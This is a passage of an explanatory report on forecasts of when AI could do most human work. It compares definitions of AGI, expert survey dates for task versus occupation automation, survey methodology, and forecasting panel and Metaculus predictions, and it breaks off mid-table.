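# When AI could do most human work, and how that compares with automating knowledge work

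## What counts as AI doing most human work, and what is the narrower claim?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For most of its history it meant mechanical power and fixed routines, as in looms, assembly lines and cash machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human perception, language or judgement. AI has extended automation to writing, programming and analysis, and through robots it may also automate much manual work. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters now publish estimates of when AI will be able to do most human work, ranging from 2027 to the next century.

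Part of that spread is real disagreement about the technology, but much of the rest arises because forecasters are predicting different events. The broadest is general substitution, when AI and robots can replace human workers in nearly all occupations, including physical ones. A narrower event is the automation of knowledge work, also called white-collar or cognitive work, whose inputs and outputs are information. Remote work is the part of knowledge work that a person can do entirely through a computer, so software could take it over without a robot body. Forecasts of sector-specific automation are narrower still and cover one occupation or industry, such as software or customer service. A forecast that AI will handle nearly all remote work by 2030 is therefore compatible with a forecast that robots will replace the last plumbers in 2080.

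The usual term for this milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), hides these differences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation. Several do not measure work. One compares an AI's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult, and another requires economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. To compare two dates based on definitions that do measure work, a reader needs to know what each forecaster counts, how much of it the AI must manage, how much the AI may cost, and whether the date is when a capable system arrives or when it is widely used.

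### Tasks, occupations and workers

A task is a single activity, such as reconciling an invoice or changing a dressing. An occupation is a named set of tasks. The labour force is the people who do the work, and they are spread very unevenly across occupations. The main American occupational database, O*NET, which the US Department of Labor sponsors, describes almost 1,000 occupations and their tasks.

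Economists tend to start from tasks, because a new technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. The effect on jobs is harder to work out. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay on AI and employment, Gans considers a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time on strategy, and demand may grow as the service gets better and cheaper. Or, with the same share of tasks automated, there may be less legal work to do and firms may need fewer lawyers. Firms can also change what the job includes. Once AI reads the scans, a hospital might combine a radiologist's consultations with supervision of the AI model, or give each to a different specialist.

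So AI could be able to automate 90% of the tasks in every occupation without being able to automate any whole occupation. Real data show a smaller gap between tasks and occupations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, used the language model GPT-4o to label each task in O*NET as remote or not, and its analyst checked a small random sample by hand. An AI that could do every remote task in the American economy would cover about 34% of all tasks, but it could do all five of the most important tasks in only about 13% of occupations, and all of the top three in only 18%.

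### How much work needs no body

The best-known estimate of how much work can be done remotely counts jobs instead. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET's surveys of workers to rule out occupations where the typical worker spends most of the time walking or running, where handling objects, operating vehicles or dealing directly with the public is very important, or where any of several similar conditions applies. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and, because they pay better than average, 46% of US wages.

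Dingel and Neiman regard the 37% as an upper bound, since their method removes only the jobs that clearly can't be done from home. It counts 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which made more sense when schools were teaching online. Excluding teachers would lower the total by about six percentage points. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gap between the 37% and its own lower figures comes from pandemic standards for adequate remote service. The units also differ, because Epoch AI's 13% is a share of occupations, regardless of their size, while the 37% is a share of jobs.

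Both figures describe where a person could work. They indicate roughly how much work a sufficiently capable AI could do without robots, but they don't estimate what AI can do, since a person at home may be doing something that no software can yet manage.

Jobs that people can do at home make up less than half of American work by both of Dingel and Neiman's measures, share of employment and share of wages. Within a single metropolitan area, the answer can depend on the measure. In San Francisco, these jobs account for 45% of employment and 58% of wages. If AI could do all of these jobs and nothing else, it could do most of the area's work measured by wages, but not by employment. The two measures agree in San Jose, where the shares are 51% and 66% and AI could do most of the work, and in Las Vegas, where they are 30% and 37% and it could not.

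Poorer countries have less remote work. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people can do more than 40% of jobs at home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but less than 25% in Mexico and Turkey. In countries with income per head under a third of the American level, the share may be only half that of the United States. These estimates are rough because they apply American descriptions of each occupation to every country, and the same job title can involve quite different work elsewhere. Still, a forecast of when AI will automate remote work covers a much smaller share of the world's labour than of America's.

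### The definitions in use

The most quoted definition of AGI, and one of the loosest, is in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It sets no limit on cost and does not specify whether "most" refers to wages, hours, jobs or output. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not repeat the definition. If "most" means more than half of American jobs or wages, Dingel and Neiman's figures imply that outperforming humans at remote work alone would not meet the definition.

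Academic surveys use stricter wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help "can accomplish every task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption". Respondents put the two milestones about 70 years apart, although they ought to fall close together because occupations are made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues also give an older, much weaker survey definition of HLMI, which requires only that a machine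 can do most professions as well as a typical human.

A third definition leaves out physical work. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, so professionals who improve with AI's help do not raise the standard. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, has used AGI in a similar sense, to mean AI that can take over nearly all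 non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects lasting months.

The narrowest milestones come from forecasters who expect AI research to be the first field to change. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, defines several. An automated coder (AC) can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can also replace the researchers, including their judgement about which experiments are worth running. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The update describes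 it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, though the model's own test covers only 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

| Milestone, from narrow to broad | What the AI must be able to do | Condition on cost or resources | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Match, without human coders, what an AI company's coders would produce without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | Coding at a leading AI company |
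| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | Do the same for research, against a staff as good as the company's best researcher | A further 1% of computing power | All AI research and development |
| All remote work: TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Fully automate 95% of US remote jobs | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | At most about 35% of US jobs, on Dingel and Neiman's count |
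| All non-physical work: AGI in the LEAP survey (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | At most five times the human cost | Remote jobs, plus non-physical jobs that people do in person |
| Most valuable work: AGI in the charter (OpenAI) | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | None | More than half, by an unstated measure |
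| All tasks or occupations: HLMI and FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Do every task, or every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Everything except work where being human is itself the advantage |

The table lists the milestones from narrow to broad, but AI could reach them in a different order because they also differ in how well AI must do the work. TED-AI covers less work than the LEAP definition but sets a higher standard, since it compares AI with top experts rather than the 90th percentile.

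The percentages are not comparable either. TED-AI must do 95% of remote jobs from end to end. The LEAP threshold applies within each occupation, so an AI could meet it and leave a tenth of the non-physical tasks in every occupation to people, with no occupation fully automated. Gans thinks a task count cannot show whether that last tenth is trivial or a bottleneck for everything else. FAOL's threshold is all occupations, so a single one that is hard to automate is enough to delay it indefinitely.

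The AI Futures Project describes a SAR as making human researchers obsolete, but its formal tests for the two narrowest milestones, the automated coder and the SAR, compare AI working alone with people working alone. An AI could pass these tests even if people and AI together do better than either alone, so a company with an automated coder could still find its engineers worth paying.

The definitions treat cost differently, which affects whether employers would use the system. Suppose an hour of a professional's work costs an employer $60. Under the LEAP definition, a system that charged $300 for the same work would still count as AGI, but an employer with no shortage of staff would have little reason to buy it unless it was faster or much better. Under HLMI, the machine must cost less than $60, so the employer would have a reason to switch as soon as it arrived. TED-AI has a quantity requirement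 instead of a price limit. The system must be able to do any 10% of the remote jobs at one time using half of the country's AI computing power, so even after TED-AI exists, there could be too few chips to replace most remote workers at once.

### Capability and deployment

A capability date is when a system that could do the work first exists, and a deployment date is when such systems do most of that work. Sarma and colleagues divide the interval between these dates into stages. A capability probably exists first inside the company that developed it, then becomes part of widely used products and workflows, and later begins to affect productivity and employment figures. Computer scientists mostly forecast the beginning of this sequence and economists mostly forecast the end, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both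 be right.

All the definitions in the table concern capability, though they differ slightly in how much they depend on actual use. The formal test for TED-AI is a hypothetical in which the system is placed in today's economy with ample money and three months to prepare, which removes nearly every practical obstacle to adoption. The LEAP definition requires a product on sale. LEAP's survey question also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the answers include the time it takes to convince experts.

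Specialists also confuse capability dates with deployment dates. Sarma and colleagues' summary describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the wording Grace and colleagues gave respondents explicitly excludes adoption, so the late dates for FAOL, whatever explains them, are not meant to be deployment dates.

### A hospital and a building firm

Hospital work illustrates all of these distinctions. The classification in the table below is only illustrative, and people who work in hospitals would disagree with some of the entries.

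| Role | Tasks software could take | Tasks that need a robot | Tasks people may want a human to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing clerk | Coding claims, chasing payments, scheduling | Almost none | Settling a dispute with a distressed family |
| Radiologist | Sorting urgent scans, reading images, drafting reports | Taking a tissue sample | Discussing an uncertain finding with a patient |
| Nurse | Charting, handover notes, checking doses | Washing, lifting, inserting a drip | Comforting someone who is frightened or dying |
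| Surgeon | Planning the operation, writing it up | Operating | Obtaining consent, answering for the result |
| Porter or cleaner | Ordering supplies, planning routes | Moving beds, disinfecting rooms | Very little |

Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do about 25% of jobs in health care and social assistance from home, and that those jobs earn 24% of the sector's wages. Among doctors, nurses and other practitioners, the share of jobs is only 5%. Suppose a hospital has 100 staff who work equal hours, with the sector's mix of jobs, and software that can do everything in the first column of tasks, including all 25 jobs that people could do from home. Measured by jobs, the software can do a quarter of the hospital's work. Measured by hours, it can do those 25 jobs plus whatever part of the other 75 goes on records, messages, scheduling and reading results. If that part exceeds one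 third, "most of the work in this hospital is automatable" is true by hours but not by jobs.

Neither count gives the number of people the hospital would employ. Nurses freed from charting might spend more time with patients, or the hospital might hire fewer nurses.

If robots could also wash, lift, operate and clean better and more cheaply than staff, every occupation in the building would be fully automatable as Grace and colleagues define it, because their definition sets aside any advantage workers have simply from being human. Patients may still refuse to hear a diagnosis from a machine. In that case, the capability date has passed but the deployment date has not, and most of the remaining payroll is in the last column of the table.

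The answer is clearer for a building firm. In the construction industry, people could do 19% of jobs from home, nearly all of them office jobs, but Dingel and Neiman's figure for construction workers themselves is zero. Software could do half of the firm's hours only if the other 81% of the staff spent about 38% of their time on information tasks, and bricklayers and roofers spend far less than that. Without robots, AI could not do most of this firm's work, whether measured in hours or in jobs.

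## What dates do AI researchers give, and why do tasks and occupations get different ones?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running source of dates from AI researchers, and the HLMI and FAOL definitions come from it. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. All the respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They know the technology well, but few are trained forecasters, and they aren't necessarily experts on surgery, shop work or the cost of robots.

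For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at five conferences and in one journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The rate was 17% in 2022, when they contacted only researchers who had published at two of the conferences. Low rates can bias the results if people with strong views about AI's future are more likely to reply. To limit this, the team kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50, after payment substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than people, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample. Researchers from the two original conferences answered much like the others, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain why the dates changed between 2022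 and 2023.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results, but the dates below come from an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), not from the survey paper. The team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. Some leaders of those companies expect AGI within one to four years, as Sarma and colleagues note, so a sample with more of their staff might have given earlier dates.

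| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Over the same two periods, the FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

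Forecasts for specific abilities changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 narrow tasks in common, and the dates for these moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. This is partly because near-term milestones have less room to move. Even so, the contrast between this one-year change and the 13-year change in the date when AI could do every task suggests that the broader forecast depends partly on general impressions of how fast the field is moving.

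### How the answers become one date

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked only some participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and only some about full automation of labor (FAOL). They got 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, so most of the people whose answers produced the HLMI date gave no usable date for FAOL.

Each answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. The researchers fit a smooth curve to these three points, using a standard family of curves called gamma distributions, so that they have a probability for every year and not just for three. Call the curve for respondent *i* Fᵢ(t), the chance that person gives the milestone of arriving by year *t*. The researchers then take the mean of all *n* curves in each year:

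F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

This date can differ from what a typical respondent believes. Suppose six out of ten researchers give a milestone an 80% chance of arriving by 2060 and the other four give it no chance. The mean is 48%, just under the 50% threshold, so the published date falls after 2060, although most of the group thinks the milestone will probably have arrived by then.

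In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested each of these steps on the 2023 data. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Still, using curves that match every point exactly hardly changed the combined result.

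The choice of averaging method has a larger effect, mainly on the later dates. With the original method, which uses the mean, FAOL doesn't reach an 80% chance until 2843. Some respondents put it centuries away, and Grace and colleagues recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years, so these responses keep the mean probability lower almost indefinitely. Adamczewski's preferred version takes the median respondent in each year and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it largely for convenience.

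All these methods hide how much the respondents disagree. The narrow band around the average in the published charts shows only how precisely the survey measures that average. In the pooled data, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In all the surveys, the researchers also randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the question. Half got a probability and had to give a year ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), while the other half got a year and had to give a probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Because of the random assignment, any large difference between the groups must come from the form of the question. The table gives the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them.

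| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People asked to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while people asked to name a probability put it 40 years away. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio when they combined the curves within each group, which gave 17 and 34 years. The published figure of 24 years, or 2047, combines both groups.

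One likely reason is that asking for a year implies the milestone will arrive. Someone asked when it becomes 90% likely has to give a number or reject the question by answering "never", while someone asked for a probability for 2043 can write zero. Neither form is obviously correct, so the choice between them alone makes the HLMI date uncertain by about as much as it changed between 2016 and the latest survey.

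The published FAOL date of 2116 also depends partly on extrapolation. The half of the sample who gave probabilities were asked about no year later than 2073, which was 50 years ahead. Their median answer for that year was 10% and their mean was 25%. For this half, the date depends on how a fitted curve continues for 43 years past the last answer, so it could change considerably without much change in what people think about the next 50 years.

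The comparison with 2016 is easier if it uses only people who named a year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 survey gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 years and a 90% chance within 200 years. In 2023, the corresponding answers were 40, 70 and 100 years. Researchers brought FAOL forward on this measure too, and the 90% estimate moved the most.

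### Digital and physical milestones

Respondents also gave dates for 39 narrow tasks and four occupations, so readers can check whether they expected AI to do physical work later than digital work. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. For occupations, machines had to be better and cheaper than human workers. That standard is stricter, so the two sets of dates are only roughly comparable.

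| Milestone | Type of work | 50% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | Digital | By 2028 |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | Digital | By 2028 |
| Write a song that passes for a hit artist's | Digital | By 2033 |
| Fold laundry | Physical | By 2033 |
| Truck driver (whole occupation) | Mostly physical | By roughly the mid-2030s |
| Retail salesperson (whole occupation) | In person | By roughly the mid-2030s |
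| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | Digital | About 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Digital | About 2050 |
| Surgeon (whole occupation) | Physical and digital | Later than truck driver |
| AI researcher (whole occupation) | Digital | Later than truck driver |

VentureBeat gave the two mathematical dates as 22 and 27 years from the survey. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do this kind of mathematics.

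Respondents put coding first, but the rest of their order does not follow the division between digital and physical work. They thought AI would fold laundry and drive trucks before it could do original mathematics or replace AI researchers, whose work is almost entirely digital. They seem to have ranked milestones by how much expertise people need for them. That may be a poor guide to what is hard for robots, since handling soft fabric is easy for almost any person but difficult for a machine.

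The changes since 2016 fit the division between knowledge work and physical work better. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, and an earlier date for AI researchers. Four occupations are too few to establish a trend, but this is the clearest sign in the surveys that researchers' expectations for the two kinds of work were diverging. The HLMI date is also a poor guide to particular jobs, because it moved 14 years earlier over the same period while the dates for three of the four occupations moved later.

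### Why the two dates contradict each other

Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) can't arrive after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A consistent person must therefore give FAOL at least as high a chance as HLMI of arriving by any given year. But in the survey, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Taken literally, the definitions make FAOL slightly easier to reach than HLMI, which makes the order of the forecast dates even stranger. HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" every task, while FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" for every occupation.

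A good nurse or site manager notices what needs doing, decides what can wait and deals with problems that nobody foresaw. These are also things that workers do, so "every task" ought to include them. Respondents may have thought of a job as more than its list of tasks, but their answers are still inconsistent.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations appears in the raw answers, whether people named years or probabilities, so the calculations didn't create it. Among those who named a year, the median date for a 50% chance was 2043 for tasks and 2093 for occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, though they point to several differences between the two sets of questions.

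### Possible explanations

Respondents may not have taken "every task" literally. In machine learning, a task is often a well-defined problem with a score attached, such as translating a text or labelling an image, so a researcher may imagine a long list of such problems and leave out the untidy parts of ordinary jobs. There is some evidence of a loose reading in the survey, where respondents dated HLMI to 2047 but the solution of a Millennium Prize problem to about 2050, although machines are supposed to be able to do every intellectual task by the HLMI date. Respondents may have excluded problems that no human has solved, but that would still be a looser reading than the wording suggests.

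Another result fits this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Respondents may have been thinking about progress in AI research when they answered the HLMI question, and about the world of work when they answered the FAOL question.

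The order of the questions probably encouraged this. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it, so they reached the FAOL question with a difficult job and a late date in mind. The HLMI question had no such lead-in. All 774 people who gave usable FAOL answers went through these steps, so the 2023 data can't show how much the steps affected their answers.

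Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. This can't explain much of the gap. For it alone to reduce a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%, respondents would have to believe that a disruption large enough to stop automation was more than 90% likely in that time. The calculation is rough because it compares medians from different groups, but that belief is far too pessimistic to be plausible.

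Doubt about automating physical jobs could explain the gap only if respondents forgot about physical work when they answered the HLMI question. HLMI covers physical tasks too, so the same doubt should otherwise delay both dates. The word "intelligence" in its name might have led respondents to overlook those tasks, and doubt about physical jobs may have influenced some people when they chose the last occupation to be automated. But the dates for single milestones suggest that respondents weren't especially doubtful about robots, since they expected machines to replace truck drivers sooner than AI researchers.

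Both questions excluded adoption, so deployment can't explain the gap if respondents followed the instructions. Some may have considered adoption anyway, because "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and trade unions more than "task" does, but the answers don't show whether they did. Even if some did, the resulting dates would be poor forecasts of deployment, because we don't know what share of respondents included adoption.

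Some answers were careless. Before calculating the 2023 dates, Grace and colleagues removed about 8% of the answers on milestones because they were incomplete or impossible, such as those that gave a milestone a lower chance of arriving by a later year than by an earlier one. Random mistakes would make the dates less precise, but they wouldn't put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI in all four surveys.

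Adamczewski also found that the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, while the HLMI answers never divide so sharply. This pattern is hard to explain by carelessness. One group seems to have assumed that FAOL will follow from general progress in AI, while the other probably thought of at least one occupation that machines won't master for a very long time. The published date of 2116 averages these two views, and perhaps few respondents expect a date close to it.

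The most convincing explanation is therefore that respondents read "every task" loosely and that the questions directed their attention to the hardest occupations. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people about both milestones in random order and leaving out the named occupations for half of them. Until then, it would be a mistake to treat the 69 years between the 2023 dates as the researchers' estimate of how long robots will lag behind software, especially since neither question separates knowledge work from physical work.

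Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and publishing the pooled date, 2073. He accepts that a purist could object that researchers have no stable opinion to measure if their answers change this much with the wording. He replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the people who named years with those who named probabilities, although that wording also has a large effect. Pooling would at least prevent people from quoting whichever date they prefer. When he checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts also presented only an HLMI date, 2059 (since revised to 2060), and acknowledged that leaving out the FAOL answers biased the result.

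If the two groups of respondents were imagining different events, the pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of either one.

### Most tasks, nearly all tasks and every task

An older survey shows how much the last few tasks can delay milestones that allow no exceptions, such as HLMI and FAOL. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked attendees at AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks people did at the time. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports that the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of those tasks within 10 years, and gave an even chance that it could do 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50.

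In calendar years, these forecasts are 2028 for 60% of tasks, 2043 for 90% and 2068 for 99%. The same people expected the first 90% to take 25 years and the next nine percentage points another 25. They gave no date for the final 1%, but if the slowdown continued, it would come well after 2068.

Respondents to the 2016 and 2022 surveys expected HLMI, meaning AI that can do every task, in about 2060. That is several years before Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents expected AI to manage 99% of tasks. The comparison is loose because both the respondents and the wording differed. But the gap is what one would expect if people who hear "every task" imagine something closer to "nearly every task", while people asked about the last few per cent notice how long those might take.

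The threshold can't explain why FAOL comes after HLMI, since both require 100%. It matters more for when AI could do most human work. Someone who takes "most" to mean more than half of all tasks would choose the first of the 2018 dates, and someone who takes it to mean all but a few would choose the last, 40 years later, even if they agreed about how quickly AI will improve.

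## What do forecasting panels and prediction platforms expect?

The AI Impacts surveys reached thousands of AI researchers, few of whom have much practice at forecasting. Forecasting panels and prediction platforms also include people who forecast regularly, let them revise their views as AI changes, and try to word each question so that someone can later judge who was right. Their forecasts still differ. One leading panel expects AI that can do nearly all non-physical work to arrive in about 2050, while users of one leading platform expect a "general" AI that could also assemble a model car to arrive in 2030.

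### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from LEAP, which surveys the same people every month and is due to run until 2028. Its 339 experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so this panel also has few people from the leading companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

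Participants give probabilities, or a range of dates or values, and explain their reasoning in writing. Official statistics or benchmark scores will settle many of the questions. For some broader ones, the organisers ask participants to predict what the panel itself will later conclude, as they did for AGI.

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that can do the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation at a high professional standard. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

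The panel's forecasts imply that the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The 2050 date is earlier because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying each of the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

Experts also disagree a lot, which the median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts in the first three waves to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explained almost none of the variation. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave significantly different answers in about 8% of comparisons, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance.

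### Why LEAP's date is so late

In the same wave, experts gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. The median expert puts 20 years between AI that can usually complete a day's programming and AI that meets LEAP's definition of AGI, and superforecasters put 19. The software dates may be too late, because METR measured a model at just over three hours in May 2026, close to what experts had forecast for the end of the year.

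Much of the 20 years is probably due to the word "every" in the definition. Suppose AI reaches the required standard in software in 2029, in law and accounting in 2033, and in some small profession that keeps few written records in 2048. LEAP's date would be 2048, although AI could have done most non-physical work, measured by hours or wages, 15 years earlier. The definition also covers non-physical work done face to face, such as counselling, where a system trained mainly on text may take longer to match a good professional.

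Requiring most of the panel to agree probably adds more time. Panelists would have to judge hundreds of occupations, most of which they know little about, and good evidence from workplaces arrives slowly. Someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2040, and experts to argue about it for another five years, should answer 2045. Delay seems more likely than an early declaration, since one clear exception is enough for a sceptic to say no, but a majority could be so impressed that they declare AGI before anyone has checked the smaller occupations. The price limit is loose and probably matters less.

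Experts expect AI to have large effects well before 2050. The institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, comparable to electricity, 24% to level 9, comparable to agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Levels 9 and 10 together received 35%, well above the rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so some experts seem to think AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

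Expectations on this scale are also rising. Among people who took part in both the first wave (summer 2025) and the eighth, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The rise was larger for superforecasters, who had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

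### Forecasts for physical work

LEAP's AGI date doesn't apply to electricians or care workers. The institute covered robotics in a separate survey wave, but its report on the AGI question doesn't include those forecasts.

One of LEAP's earlier questions concerns a mostly physical occupation. The median expert expected self-driving cars to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The closest equivalent for knowledge work is the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, which the median expert expected to reach 18% in 2030, up from about 4%. The percentages are similar, but a self-driving car replaces the driver for the whole trip, while a person using generative AI is still working. Driving may be a poor guide to other manual work, since a car does not have to handle objects.

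Forecasts for more versatile robots come from Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can make predictions and earn points for accuracy. As of July 2026, the 112 people who had answered its question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a company would sell a robot for under $20,000 that could learn new tasks from video. Such a robot might still be unable to do a job. In comments on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a forecast of employment in those occupations, professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky describes humanoid robots as still experimental, slow and expensive. Another professional forecaster, Yann Riviere, points out that replacing seven million workers would take a lot of robots, however capable.

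### Two definitions of general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus also has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by the platform user Anthony (2020), which originally appeared on Metaculus as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The harder one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps a copy of its conditions. Both require one unified system to pass every test, including a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

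| | "Weakly general" AI, original wording | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; a top-quarter score in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | An average of 90% on exam-style questions from many fields |
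| Other software tests | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve a set of programming problems |
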